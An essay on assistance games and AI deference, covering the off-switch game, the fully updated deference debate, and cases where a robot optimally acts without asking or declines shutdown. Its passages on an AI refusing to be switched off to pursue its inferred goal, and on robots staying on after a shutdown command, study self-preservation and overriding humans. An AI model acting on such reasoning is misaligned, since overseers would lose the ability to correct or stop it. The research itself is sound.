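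The supervisor and the robot could agree that the long way means a puddle and the wide detour means a dislike. If both follow this convention, the robot always knows which one is meant. The opposite convention works just as well if both follow it. But if they follow different conventions, the robot is always wrong and would do better to guess. Fisac and colleagues give a simpler example, in which a person presses a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. Pressing blue for blue is the obvious choice, but if the robot is sure to fetch the red object when she presses blue, she should press blue when she wants red.

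Both conventions are stable, but they are not equally good. Suppose the wide detour gives her 1 unit less reward than the long way. If the detour signals a dislike, she needs it only once and loses 1 unit in total. If it signals a puddle and one working day in ten is wet, she loses 0.1 units a day on average, which adds up to more than 1 unit after ten working days. Even so, neither party gains by abandoning the puddle convention unilaterally, provided that a misunderstanding would lose them more than 1 unit.

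When several conventions would work, people often settle on the one that stands out, which economists call a focal point. In the block game, one convention stands out because, even when people aren't teaching, only someone who wants the tall shape would start on top. Whether there is a puddle or the person has a dislike, her ordinary behaviour is the same, so neither convention stands out.

Her plans for later trips may favour one convention, though. If she is warning about a puddle, she wants the robot back in the corridor tomorrow. That gives her a reason to avoid the wide detour, which makes a literal robot slightly more likely to stay away for good. If she dislikes robots there, she wants that effect. A robot that expects her to think this far ahead would take the long way to mean a puddle and the wide detour to mean a dislike, which is also the convention that takes less effort. She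 could also teach the robot about the puddle more simply by leading it to where its camera can see the water.

### When the robot cannot tell whether she is teaching

All of this assumes that she is teaching. On many days she will walk to the ward without trying to teach the robot anything, and the pragmatic robot will wrongly interpret her route as a lesson. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is worse to take a teacher literally or to read a lesson into ordinary behaviour.

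They proved that reading in a lesson is never the better of the two mistakes, in any game where the human and the robot share a payoff. Call the literal human H₀ and the teacher H₁, and let R₀ and R₁ be the robots that respond best to each. The payoffs U then rank as follows:

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

Each step follows from a definition. R₁ is the best response to the teacher, so no other robot does better with her. The teacher chose her behaviour to improve on the literal human's when the robot is R₀, so she does at least as well with R₀ as the literal human does. R₀ is the best response to the literal human, so R₁ can't do better than R₀ with the literal human. The argument holds even if the teacher teaches imperfectly, as long as she does no worse with R₀ than the literal human does.

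The block game illustrates the ranking. With b = 0.2 and robots that always take their best action, the average payoffs are:

| | Person just building | Person teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pragmatic robot | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The literal robot always builds the tall shape, which is right 80 per cent of the time. The pragmatic robot is always right when the human is teaching. But a human who wants the tall shape and isn't teaching puts her block at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot then builds the low shape by mistake.

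The theorem compares the two mistakes and does not show that a robot should always interpret people literally. In this game, the pragmatic robot does better on average when more than half of the people it meets are teaching.

Data from people favoured literal reading more strongly. Milli and Dragan took the demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment and had each robot guess which of the eight combinations of safe and dangerous colours the person had in mind. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. The pragmatic robot also did slightly worse than the literal one with the teachers themselves. That difference was not statistically significant, but the pragmatic robot was built for teachers and should have done clearly better with them.

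Part of the explanation is that some people asked to teach didn't do much teaching. The teaching model described only 70 per cent of those asked better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 30 per cent behaved literally and the rest taught, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot was still more accurate, so real teachers must differ from the model in other ways that the researchers could not identify.

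Giving the robot a more accurate model of people did not help either. A model that mixed literal and teaching behaviour predicted the teachers' moves far better than either alone, but a robot that used it guessed no better. Milli and Dragan explain that a model can be good at predicting what people do and bad at working back to what they want. In their constructed example, one model predicts nine observed actions better than another does. But by a direct count it gives the true wants behind those actions a joint probability of only 0.125, compared with 0.148 for the model that predicts worse. (The paper misprints an exponent in the second figure, but its conclusion holds.)

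The data come from 60 people teaching another person, not a robot, on a single small grid. The 2018 follow-up found that human watchers learned more when they believed the demonstrator was teaching, so a pragmatic reading can work if the reader understands well enough how people teach. The robot's model of teaching wasn't good enough for this, although it was the best fit available.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* also replies that a pragmatic robot responds more to what the human does, whether or not its model of people is accurate, and that this gives her more control over the outcome. In the block game, someone who wants the low shape can never get it from the literal robot but always gets it from the pragmatic one. But people who want the tall shape and don't know what a block at the side means to the robot are worse off with the pragmatic one. A designer who can explain the convention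 to users has a good case for the pragmatic robot, but literal reading is the safer starting point for a robot that works among strangers.

### Instructions and descriptions

The supervisor can also talk. She can give an instruction, which names an action ("take the long way"), or a description, which names what is good or bad ("the short corridor is a poor route"). In two 2022 papers, *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* and *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues worked out when each is better.

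Their setting is mushroom picking. A mushroom has one of three colours and one of three textures, and each of these features adds a fixed amount to its value. The guide knows the amounts and the listener doesn't. The listener visits H patches, each with three kinds of mushroom, and picks one at each. The guide sees only the first patch and makes a single statement before the listener starts. The value of what she tells the listener is

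U = (1/H) · U_present + (1 − 1/H) · U_future

where U_present is what the listener earns at the patch she can see and U_future is the average over all possible patches. With H = 1 only the present counts, and as H grows, what matters is how well her statement carries over to patches she has never seen.

When H = 1, an instruction is best because the speaker can always name the best mushroom in view. It is of little use later, because a listener told to take the spotted red mushroom has to choose at random in a patch without one. A description such as "blue is −2" applies wherever there is a blue mushroom. In the simulations, speakers who could use either kind of statement gave only descriptions when H was above 2.

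A pragmatic listener can infer the guide's values from her choice of statement, but it also has to know whether she was thinking about this patch or about many. A simulated listener that assumed the guide was thinking further ahead than she was generalised too widely and did worse than a literal one. This is the same problem that Milli and Dragan raised. The remedy is to infer how far ahead she was thinking together with her values, since an instruction suggests that she had only this patch in mind.

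In the second paper, Sumers and colleagues tested this on 99 people acting as guides. Each advised 28 tourists who were going to visit one, two or four patches, giving 2,772 statements in total. As predicted, the guides favoured instructions for tourists visiting one patch and descriptions for those visiting more. The table gives the average value that different simulated listeners would then earn at a randomly chosen patch. A listener who knew every value would average 1.75.

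| Listener | Average value at a new patch |
|---|---|
| Literal | 0.79 |
| Pragmatic, assumes one patch | 0.83 |
| Pragmatic, assumes four patches | 0.91 |
| Pragmatic, knows the number of patches | 0.93 |
| Pragmatic, infers the number of patches | 0.94 |

All the pragmatic listeners beat the literal one, unlike in the experiment with coloured tiles. One reason may be that every guide here was trying to help, so the listener could be wrong only about how far ahead the guide was thinking. The advice also gave a head start to listeners who kept learning by trial. After 25 picks, a learner without advice had lost 12.1 points compared with perfect choices, while one that had interpreted a guide's statement pragmatically, inferring the number of patches, had lost 9.6.

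The gain came entirely from instructions. On the 1,203 instructions, the pragmatic listener that inferred the horizon earned 0.42 more than the literal one on average, and on the 1,569 descriptions it earned 0.07 less. In the speaker model, the guide exaggerates when that would improve the listener's choices, for example by calling spotted mushrooms +2 when they are worth +1. The pragmatic listener therefore allowed for exaggeration, but the guides almost always gave the true value, whereas Ho and colleagues found that people who teach with actions take exaggerated routes. A robot should therefore infer the reason behind an instruction but interpret a description more or less literally.

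### Which words separate a fact from a want

Knowing whether a statement is an instruction or a description is not enough to tell whether it reveals a fact or a want. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* treats descriptions as information about the world, while *How to talk so AI will learn* treats them as information about the reward function. This difference doesn't matter in the mushroom example, because a poisonous mushroom is poisonous for everyone and stays poisonous, but it does matter in the corridor example.

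| What the supervisor says | What the robot can learn from it |
|---|---|
| "Take the long way." | What to do now, but neither a fact nor a want |
| "The short corridor is a poor route." | What the route is worth, but not whether the floor or her taste makes it so |
| "The floor in the short corridor is wet." | A fact, which the robot can check |
| "I don't want robots in the short corridor." | A want, on which she is the authority |
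| "Take the long way until the floor dries." | A fact, and also that she has no lasting objection |

The second statement is a description in Sumers and colleagues' sense, and it could mislead the robot. Their listeners do well with descriptions because a feature has the same value in every patch, but the corridor's value changes when the floor dries. "The floor is wet" is more useful because the robot can combine it with what it knows about floors.

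What she leaves out can also matter. If someone says they ate some of the cookies, we usually infer that a few are left, because they could just as easily have said "all." The same reasoning made a dislike less likely earlier, when she explained a correction by mentioning only the floor.

Most requests both pick out an option and hint at the speaker's preferences. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a traveller who tells a booking assistant, "I'd like the JetBlue flight." This hints that she cares about the airline, since she could have called it the expensive one. In the paper's data, participants described the flights they wanted according to preferences they had been assigned. A model then had to infer those preferences from the descriptions and use them to choose among three new flights. It chose correctly 52.8 per cent of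 the time when it learned only from which flight the words referred to, 57.8 per cent when it learned only from how the words described the traveller's tastes, and 59.1 per cent when it learned from both.

Either source does better than guessing, which would be right a third of the time, but combining them adds little to the words alone. Lin and colleagues tested the model on the games in which people had communicated best, so it may do worse with less careful speakers. They also note that their model can't determine whether someone who asks for "the cheap JetBlue flight" likes JetBlue or is just using the name to identify the flight.

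An assistant that works through text has the same difficulty when a user objects to its answer. If she says the meeting is on Tuesday, the assistant can check the calendar, but whether a summary is too long is up to her. "That's not right" could be either kind of objection, and the assistant should find out which before it changes anything beyond that answer.

Words also depend on teacher and learner seeing the same things. *Show or Tell?* (2020) reports a cooperative teaching game in which the two sometimes perceived their surroundings differently. The mismatch hurt teaching by language more than teaching by demonstration, although demonstrations conveyed fine distinctions less well. "Keep off the shiny tiles" doesn't help a robot whose camera can't detect the shine, but the robot can still follow the supervisor around them. Likewise, if she has seen a puddle that the robot can't see, her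 detour will get it safely past today, but she will need to choose her words carefully to explain why.

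## Deferring to a human who knows more

When the robot can't tell why its supervisor objects to the short corridor, it can announce its plan and let her decide. Computer scientists study this kind of deference with a small assistance game about an off switch. A robot with a fixed goal, such as fetching coffee, has a reason to disable its switch, because it can't achieve the goal once someone has turned it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether a robot that serves a human's goal, but is unsure what that goal is, has a reason to leave the switch alone.

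### The off-switch game

The game has one possible action, such as a trip down the short corridor, whose value to the human is U. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability for each value U might take. Both receive the same payoff. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act without giving her a chance to stop it, for a payoff of U. It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for her to either allow it, for a payoff of U, or switch the robot off, for a payoff of 0.

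Suppose U is +4 with probability 0.7 and −6 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1.0 on average. If the robot waits, and she approves the trip exactly when U is positive, the average is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.8. The gain from deferring is therefore 1.8. In general it is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The first term is the average when somebody picks the better option for each value of U, and the second is the average when the robot picks once, before it knows U. The gain is never negative, because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the trip could turn out either good or bad. Even if the robot gave a good trip a probability of 0.99, waiting would gain 0.06.

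This works only if the human's decision depends on U. If lightning switched the robot off at random on 30 per cent of its trips, a robot without a lightning conductor would earn 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.7 on average, less than the 1.0 it could earn with one.

She also has to be right often enough. Suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability ε, whatever U is. Her mistakes lose 2.8ε on average by stopping good trips and another 1.8ε by letting bad ones through. Deferring is then worth 2.8 − 4.6ε, so it is better than acting at once as long as she errs less than about 39 per cent of the time.

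### The premises

The argument for waiting has eight premises:

1. The robot's payoff is the human's payoff.
2. The robot is unsure whether the action would be good or bad for her.
3. She knows which it is.
4. She approves a good action and stops a bad one.
5. Her decision reaches the robot undistorted.
6. Asking her and waiting for an answer cost nothing.
7. The robot chooses the option with the highest expected payoff.
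8. The game ends after this decision, and the robot has no other way to learn about U.

None of these premises concerns why U is high or low, so it again makes no difference whether the problem is a puddle or a dislike of robots. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trace the incentive to the robot's uncertainty about the human's preferences, but their argument also covers uncertainty about facts. A robot that knew her utility function exactly could still choose something disastrous because it lacked a fact that she had, as they acknowledge in a footnote, and it would have just as much reason to wait.

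Uncertainty alone doesn't make waiting worthwhile either. Suppose the only open question is whether the floor is wet, and neither the supervisor nor the robot can see it. She would approve every trip, since a trip is worth 1.0 on average, and waiting would be worth the same as acting. The gain from waiting comes from her informational advantage, which means she knows something relevant to the decision that the robot doesn't.

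### When neither sees everything

She does not need to know U exactly. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* gives each party its own observations of the world state, which for this purpose includes what she wants. The robot's observations are redundant if they add nothing about the state once hers are known:

P(s | oᴴ, oᴿ) = P(s | oᴴ)

If the robot's observations add nothing to the human's, there is an optimal policy pair in which the robot always waits. The original game is the special case where the human sees everything that matters. Conversely, if the human's observations add nothing to the robot's, there is an optimal pair in which the robot never waits.

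For example, suppose the supervisor can't see the corridor but has a moisture meter there, which is right 90 per cent of the time on both wet and dry floors. The robot receives the meter's reading over a radio link that swaps "wet" and "dry" one time in five. As before, the floor is dry with probability 0.7, and a trip is worth +4 on a dry floor and −6 on a wet one.

| What the robot does | Expected value |
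|---|---|
| Always takes the short corridor | 1.00 |
| Takes it if its own copy of the reading is "dry", and otherwise stays put | 1.60 |
| Takes it if its own copy is "dry", and otherwise waits for her | 2.07 |
| Always waits for her | 2.34 |

The robot does best by always waiting, even though she sometimes sends it onto a wet floor. Its copy of her reading contains no information about the floor that her reading lacks, so she can do as well alone as they could by pooling what they know. The value is the same as with a supervisor who sees the floor perfectly but presses the wrong button one time in ten (2.8 − 0.46 = 2.34).

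The theorem compares what the two parties have seen and assumes that the human draws the right conclusion from the evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The toddler may see everything the car sees, but the car shouldn't offer him an off switch.

The human could lose her advantage in knowing about the floor if the robot got a camera in the corridor, but no camera can show the robot what she wants. If the human and the robot have each seen something the other hasn't, neither half of the theorem applies, and the robot should sometimes act without asking.

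### An advantage that runs out

If the robot faces the same choice every day, and only θ, the supervisor's lasting wish, determines whether the trip is good, the robot learns the answer from a rational supervisor's decision on the first day. On the second day, acting and waiting are both worth 4 if she approved, and staying put and waiting are both worth 0 if she stopped the robot. Either way, the gain from deferring falls from 1.8 to zero.

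If the right choice depends on whether the floor is wet, and it is wet on 30 per cent of days independently of the day before, the robot learns nothing about Tuesday from her decision on Monday, so the gain of 1.8 recurs every day. The table also shows the result when she errs 10 per cent of the time and the robot knows this.

| What decides whether the trip is good | Her error rate | Gain on day 1 | Gain on day 2 if she approved | Gain on day 2 if she stopped it |
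|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lasting wish | 0 | 1.80 | 0 | 0 |
| A lasting wish | 10% | 1.34 | −0.14 | 0.26 |
| A fact that changes daily | 0 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| A fact that changes daily | 10% | 1.34 | 1.34 | 1.34 |

After a single approval, the robot that knows the human sometimes errs does worse on the second day's trip if it waits. By then it is 95 per cent sure that she doesn't mind, so a veto would more likely be a slip than evidence worth acting on.

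Over ten days, deferring about a wish is worth as much as deferring about the floor. A robot that never asks earns 10 on average. If the right action depends on a wish, a robot that asks on the first day and then acts on the answer earns 28. If the right action depends on the floor, the robot has to ask every day to earn 28, and asking only on the first day earns 11.8.

These results depend on whether the human's information goes out of date, and the difference between facts and wants predicts this only roughly. Even if her wants never change, she can gain a new advantage over the robot whenever it proposes something new, because approving one action shows only that this action is better than doing nothing.

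### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has long objected that the robot will eventually have no reason to defer. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection and reports an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, a co-inventor of the off-switch game.

In the article's example, an AI thinks people are equally likely to want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, but its programmer lunges for the off switch, so blue is evidently wrong. If the AI now guesses between the other two, or makes half of each, it can expect to achieve half the possible value. If it lets itself be switched off, people will pursue what they want themselves. By the AI's own standard, this is better than guessing if they achieve more than half of what the AI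 could achieve by knowing what they wanted.

This is the reasoning of the off-switch game, and Yudkowsky argues that it leaves out an option. The AI can refuse to be switched off, find out which of the two things people want, and then produce it. If the AI is much more capable than people are, this is better than all the other options. The AI can stop deferring while it is still uncertain about θ, as long as it expects to learn nothing more. If it can foresee reaching that point, it has a reason to protect itself now.

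The calculation for the second day confirms that the objection is right about lasting wishes. The online discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* makes the point more generally. An agent that is unsure of its goal is cautious only while it expects to learn more about that goal. Once it expects to learn nothing more, it maximises the average over the goals it still considers possible, and its remaining uncertainty doesn't make it defer.

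Deliberately keeping the robot uncertain makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated robots whose uncertainty about U was larger or smaller than their evidence justified. The human got the most value when the uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty gave the robot a stronger incentive to wait but made its choices worse, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

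Defenders of assistance games reply that a robot that has learned what the human wants doesn't need to defer to her, just as caring parents don't grant a toddler's wish, made in a tantrum, that they were dead. They also argue that the robot would not stop learning early. With a billion years ahead of it, the robot would do well to spend a thousand of them on one more question about human wishes if the answer had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of everything afterwards. A participant in the same online discussion accepts that such a system would prevent people from shutting it down, and calls it "aligned but not corrigible".

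Both sides agree that the fully updated robot doesn't defer, but they disagree about whether it will have learned the right thing. Russell replies to Yudkowsky that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers gave the true goal a probability of zero at the start. He adds that if the AI's goal were only 0.1 per cent off, people would probably still get far more of what they want than they could achieve unaided. Yudkowsky thinks any learning rule people can now write down would end up far from human values, and that maximising the result would destroy everything people care about.

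A small error in the robot's list of the supervisor's possible wishes is enough to cause the problem in the corridor. Suppose she doesn't mind robots except on visiting days, which are three days in ten. The robot considers only "she minds" and "she doesn't mind", and expects her to make a mistake 10 per cent of the time. Over ten days she approves seven trips and stops the three on visiting days. The robot is now 99.99 per cent sure that she doesn't mind, and treats the three stops as mistakes. It calculates that waiting for her would only lose value. But the trip is worth +4 on ordinary days and −6 on visiting days, so waiting would still gain 1.8 a day on average.

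Over a few months, a robot that could also revise its assumption about her error rate would detect that she stops it three times as often as slips would explain. But its designers would have to foresee that this assumption might be wrong and build the robot to test it.

The human's recurring advantage in knowledge helps only a little. A robot that is sure of her wishes still has a reason to wait for her if she can see the floor and it can't. But if it has inferred the wrong goal, it would use what she knows to pursue that goal. It could also get the same benefit by asking whether the floor was wet and deciding for itself. A robot that could sense the floor better than she can would not need to ask.

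The off-switch game helps people least when the robot is mistaken about their goals, even though that may be why they want an off switch. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, assumes that the first version of an advanced system will probably contain errors, and argues that it should still accept human redirection. According to MIRI's *New paper*, an announcement of this work, Carey wants systems that obey a shutdown command as long as one small, verified module works, even if the designers got the prior or the reward function wrong. Carey also finds difficulties with the simple ways of achieving this within assistance games, so the proposal clarifies the goal more than it shows how to reach it.

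### A human who sends the wrong signal

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, challenges the premises that the human decides correctly and that the robot receives her decision undistorted. In an example taken from Russell, a robot assistant, Rob, considers booking a hotel for Alice and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking is worth 40 on average. If Alice always approves when she would like the hotel and rejects it when she wouldn't, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If her signal is wrong with probability ε, perhaps because Rob mishears her or she isn't honest with herself, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε. Rob should book without asking if ε is above about 1.2 per cent.

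The corridor robot tolerated errors up to 39 per cent. When the robot would otherwise act, the threshold is

ε* = L / (G + L)

where G is the expected benefit of the good cases and L is the expected harm of the bad ones. In the corridor these are 2.8 and 1.8, and in the hotel example they are 40.5 and 0.5. Rob is so confident that the hotel is a good idea that even rare errors by Alice do more damage than her vetoes prevent.

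Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare deferring with the theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. Neth shows that the comparison can fail, because deferring gives Rob information but also takes away the option of ignoring it. If Alice's signal is wrong 2 per cent of the time, deferring is worth slightly less than 40, but hearing her answer and then choosing freely is worth exactly 40, because Rob would book regardless of her answer. So an assistant can value what people tell it and still overrule them.

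Rob may be right to overrule Alice. If she rejects the hotel, she probably does dislike it, but booking it would then lose only 5 on average, while not booking it would give up 45 on average if her signal was wrong. Neth accepts that overruling her can be reasonable if Rob's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to protect people from designers who can't write down the right reward function, and the right prior over reward functions is presumably just as hard to write down.

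Under the formula, whether a robot should defer depends heavily on how likely it thinks serious harm is. Suppose it is considering a plan that would probably do 40 units of good but might do 10,000 units of harm. If it gives the harm a probability of one in a thousand, the expected harm L is about 10, and it should wait for a human who errs up to 20 per cent of the time. If it gives the harm a probability of one in ten million, it should wait only if she errs less than about 0.0025 per cent of the time. A robot that has wrongly ruled out disaster will therefore defer to hardly anyone.

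The pattern of her mistakes matters as well as their number. Let e₁ be the probability that she stops a good trip and e₂ the probability that she lets a bad one through. The gain from deferring in the corridor is then

1.8 · (1 − e₂) − 2.8 · e₁

If the human approves everything, the robot neither gains nor loses by asking. If she stops everything, it loses 1.0. Deferring can therefore be a mistake only if she vetoes good actions when the robot would otherwise act, or approves bad ones when it would otherwise do nothing. A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by deferring to either kind of human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such a robot has no reason to defer unless the human is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that uncertainty is necessary for deference to a boundedly rational human who signals her preferences.

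### A robot that avoids information, and answers that cost something

Neth also questions whether the robot would choose by expected payoff. Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and some allow imprecise probabilities. Agents that follow these theories sometimes refuse free information because it might mislead them.

In an extreme case, the robot judges each option only by its worst possible outcome. If the supervisor never errs, waiting for her decision is still safe, since the outcome is never worse than 0. But if she might wrongly approve a trip, waiting could end at −6, and the robot would switch itself off rather than ask, which is inconvenient but harmless. Now suppose the robot is carrying medicine, and failing to deliver it could lose 10, while going down the corridor could lose at most 6. The robot would go ahead without asking, because she might wrongly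 stop it.

Neth adds that a robot might doubt its own ability to apply Bayes' rule, since exact updating is computationally intractable in general and any physical machine can malfunction. If a robot gives even a small probability to updating wrongly, then in some situations it maximises expected utility by refusing to learn. This matters when the robot makes the final choice after hearing from the human, but not when her veto takes effect automatically, because the outcome then doesn't depend on how well the robot updates.

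Neth concludes that the assumptions needed to prove that robots defer may not hold for real systems, and that researchers can prove very little with weaker ones. His examples do not show how often real systems would refuse to defer, though he points out that even one refusal could be catastrophic if the action is irreversible.

Answering questions also takes up the human's time. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, imagine a household robot that asks whether to shut off each time it is about to pick up a mug or rinse a plate. It would never do anything unwanted, but it would ask so often that nobody would keep it. An optimal robot therefore sometimes acts without asking. In the corridor example, if the value of the trip depends on a fact, the robot should ask each day only if the loss to her from the interruption is less than 1.8. If it depends on a lasting wish,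 one question can improve ten days of trips, so it is worth asking even if the loss is almost 18.

Other robots can also make waiting risky. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond) describes two countries that each have an AI system that would normally wait for human approval. If each system expects that the other might act first, waiting risks losing a strategic advantage, so both may act without asking.

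Freedman and Gleave also extend the game beyond one decision. A robot has 100 rounds and two possible actions. It proposes the first, and the human tells it to shut off. If this were the only round, it would have no reason to refuse. But with 99 rounds left, it might learn that the human likes the second action, and if that action is worth 4 a round, shutting off would lose 396. The optimal robot stays on, does nothing that round, and proposes the second action in the next.

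They repair this by letting the human say "wait" as well as "shut off". A rational human who wants the second action will then say "wait", so the robot can infer from "shut off" that it has nothing useful to offer. The repair works only if she understands what each answer will lead to. Freedman and Gleave point out that their robots usually fail mildly, by pausing or asking again, and seldom carry out an action she has just rejected. They suggest treating deference as a matter of degree.

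### Trusting her decisions

How good does a human's judgement have to be before the robot should leave a decision to her? Philosophers ask a similar question about experts. Deferring to an expert could naturally mean adopting her probability for something as soon as you know it, but this definition fails if she is unsure how good her own judgement is. If you know that she is the expert and she doubts it, you can't consistently adopt her probability that she is the expert.

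The most popular repair is to adopt the probabilities the expert would have if she knew she was the expert. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows that this is too weak. Suppose there are two possibilities, you have no idea which is true, and the expert always gives a probability of 0.8 to the false one. You can satisfy the repaired principle even though she would lose every bet you let her place for you.

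Dorst and colleagues propose that you defer to an expert when you would prefer to make any decision using her probabilities instead of your own. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call total trust. For every quantity X and every number t,

E[X | her estimate of X is at least t] ≥ t

where E is your own expectation. If you learn only that her estimate is at least t, yours should be at least t too. They also prove that total trust is equivalent to expecting her estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) takes up measures that score all her estimates together.

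The off-switch game needs only a small part of this, with X equal to U and t equal to 0. The robot should expect U to be at least 0 if the human approves the action, and at most 0 if she stops it. Waiting is at least as good as either acting or switching off exactly when both conditions hold. The second condition fails in the hotel example with 2 per cent misleading signals, because Rob expects the hotel to be worth about +2.8 even after Alice has rejected it.

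The essay *Local Trust* explains that trusting her in this sense doesn't require her to be well calibrated. Suppose that half the time the supervisor is certain the floor is dry, and the other half she is 75 per cent sure. She is always right when she is certain, but when she is 75 per cent sure, the floor is dry only 65 per cent of the time. A robot that knows this should not adopt her figure of 75 per cent. But if it must choose between her judgement and its own before it learns how sure she is, it never does worse by letting her decide, whatever is at stake. For example, if the trip is worthwhile only when the floor is at least 80 per cent likely to be dry, she approves it only when she is certain. Without knowing how sure she is, the robot would put the probability at 82.5 per cent and always go.

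At some stakes, the robot could do even better if it could ask how sure she was and correct for her overconfidence. It can therefore prefer her judgement to its own present judgement while also preferring to learn what she knows and decide for itself, as Yudkowsky expects a capable robot to do.

Total trust covers every possible decision, and few people deserve that much. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) applies the theorem to a person deciding whether to delegate to an AI agent that shares her payoffs. She should be willing to hand over every decision only if she totally trusts the agent, which is rare in practice, according to the paper. Dorst and colleagues allow for trust that is limited to certain questions. You might let a weather forecaster decide whether you take an umbrella, but not whether you throw out last week's bananas. Similarly, the robot can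 defer to its supervisor about the short corridor without also deferring to her about when to recharge its battery.

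## When the robot also knows something the human does not

The supervisor at the off switch knows everything that matters, including anything the robot knows. Real assistants also collect information that their users don't have. A robot may have a camera where its supervisor has none, and a program that has just read a thousand files knows things about them that its user doesn't. When the human and the robot have each seen something the other hasn't, the robot's choice between acting and asking also gives the human a clue about what it has seen.

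### The File Deletion Game

In the main example of *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a woman wants a robot assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The robot's code for the job is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on 1.0, or modern code, which works only on 2.0, and only the robot knows which. The robot can run the code at once, drop the task for a payoff of 0, or ask her whether to run it. The table gives the payoff from running the code.

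| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes a 1.0 computer. Legacy code on a 2.0 computer just fails to delete the files.

If the robot always asks, the woman sees only her version, so she averages over the two kinds of code. On version 1.0 the average is (3 − 5)/2 = −1, and she says no. On version 2.0 it is (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, and she says yes. The four cases are equally probable, so the pair gets (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average.

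The human and the robot do better if the robot runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She still says yes only on 2.0, and the average payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. No other pair of policies does as well. So under the best policies, the robot sometimes denies a perfectly rational human the chance to stop it, which it never needs to do if she has seen everything the robot has.

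The robot should not ask about legacy code because the human's answer can depend only on the version. If she says no on 1.0 and yes on 2.0, she is always right about modern code, but she would always stop legacy code that works and allow legacy code that fails.

If she knows the robot's policy, she can infer from the question that the code is modern. In this game she would give the same answers without that inference, but it becomes useful if we change one payoff. Suppose legacy code on 1.0 is worth 7 instead of 3. Running code on 1.0 is now worth (7 − 5)/2 = 1 on average, so if she infers nothing from the question, she says yes on both versions, and the pair gets 1.5. If she realizes that the robot asks only about modern code, she says no on 1.0, and the pair gets (7 − 1 + 5)/4 = 2.75.

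The human and the robot also have to choose what the question will mean. In the original game, a robot that ran modern code and asked only about legacy code would get 3/4 on average, even with a human who understood the policy perfectly.

### Better information, less deference

The same researchers show that the robot does not always wait more often as the human learns more. In their variant, the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, each with probability one third, and the code is equally likely to be type A or type B.

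| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that she can see only the first digit of the version number. If it is 1, running the code is worth −3/4 on average, so she says no. If it is 2, she says yes. The robot does best by always asking, and the pair gets (3 + 3)/6 = 1. (An appendix to the paper misprints this value as 2/3.)

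Now suppose she sees the full version number. If the robot still asks every time, she says no on 1.0 and yes on the other two, and the average rises to 7/6. Those answers suit type B code, but with type A they stop a gain of 1 on version 1.0 and allow a loss of 2 on version 1.1. If the robot runs type A code without asking and asks only about type B, the average is (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3. So the robot asks a better-informed human half as often.

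Giving the robot less information can have the same effect. In another example from the paper, an assistant offers to fix all the bugs in a programmer's code but sometimes introduces new ones. The programmer is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and the three possible numbers of bugs are equally likely.

| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

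An assistant that can count the bugs fixes them without asking when there are many, and otherwise asks. When asked, novices say yes and experts say no, so the pair gets every gain and no loss, for an average of 11/6. An assistant that can't tell "some" from "many" must treat the two cases the same way. It fixes the bugs without asking in both and asks only when there are few, for an average of 5/3. A designer who limited the assistant's sensors to make it defer more would get less deference and a worse result.

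Extra information never lowers the best average payoff the pair can reach. It lets them divide the work in new ways, and the best division may have the robot ask more or less often. In the version example, the woman gains from seeing the whole number even though the robot asks her less.

Who holds the information also matters. Suppose a trip gains 2 if two hidden digits differ and loses 1 if they match. If the human sees one digit and the robot sees the other, they can average 3/4. If the human learns only whether the digits match and the robot sees nothing, the robot always asks and they average 1. They do better in the second case, even though she learns less than the two digits together would reveal, because the decision depends only on whether the digits match.

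### When the two can talk

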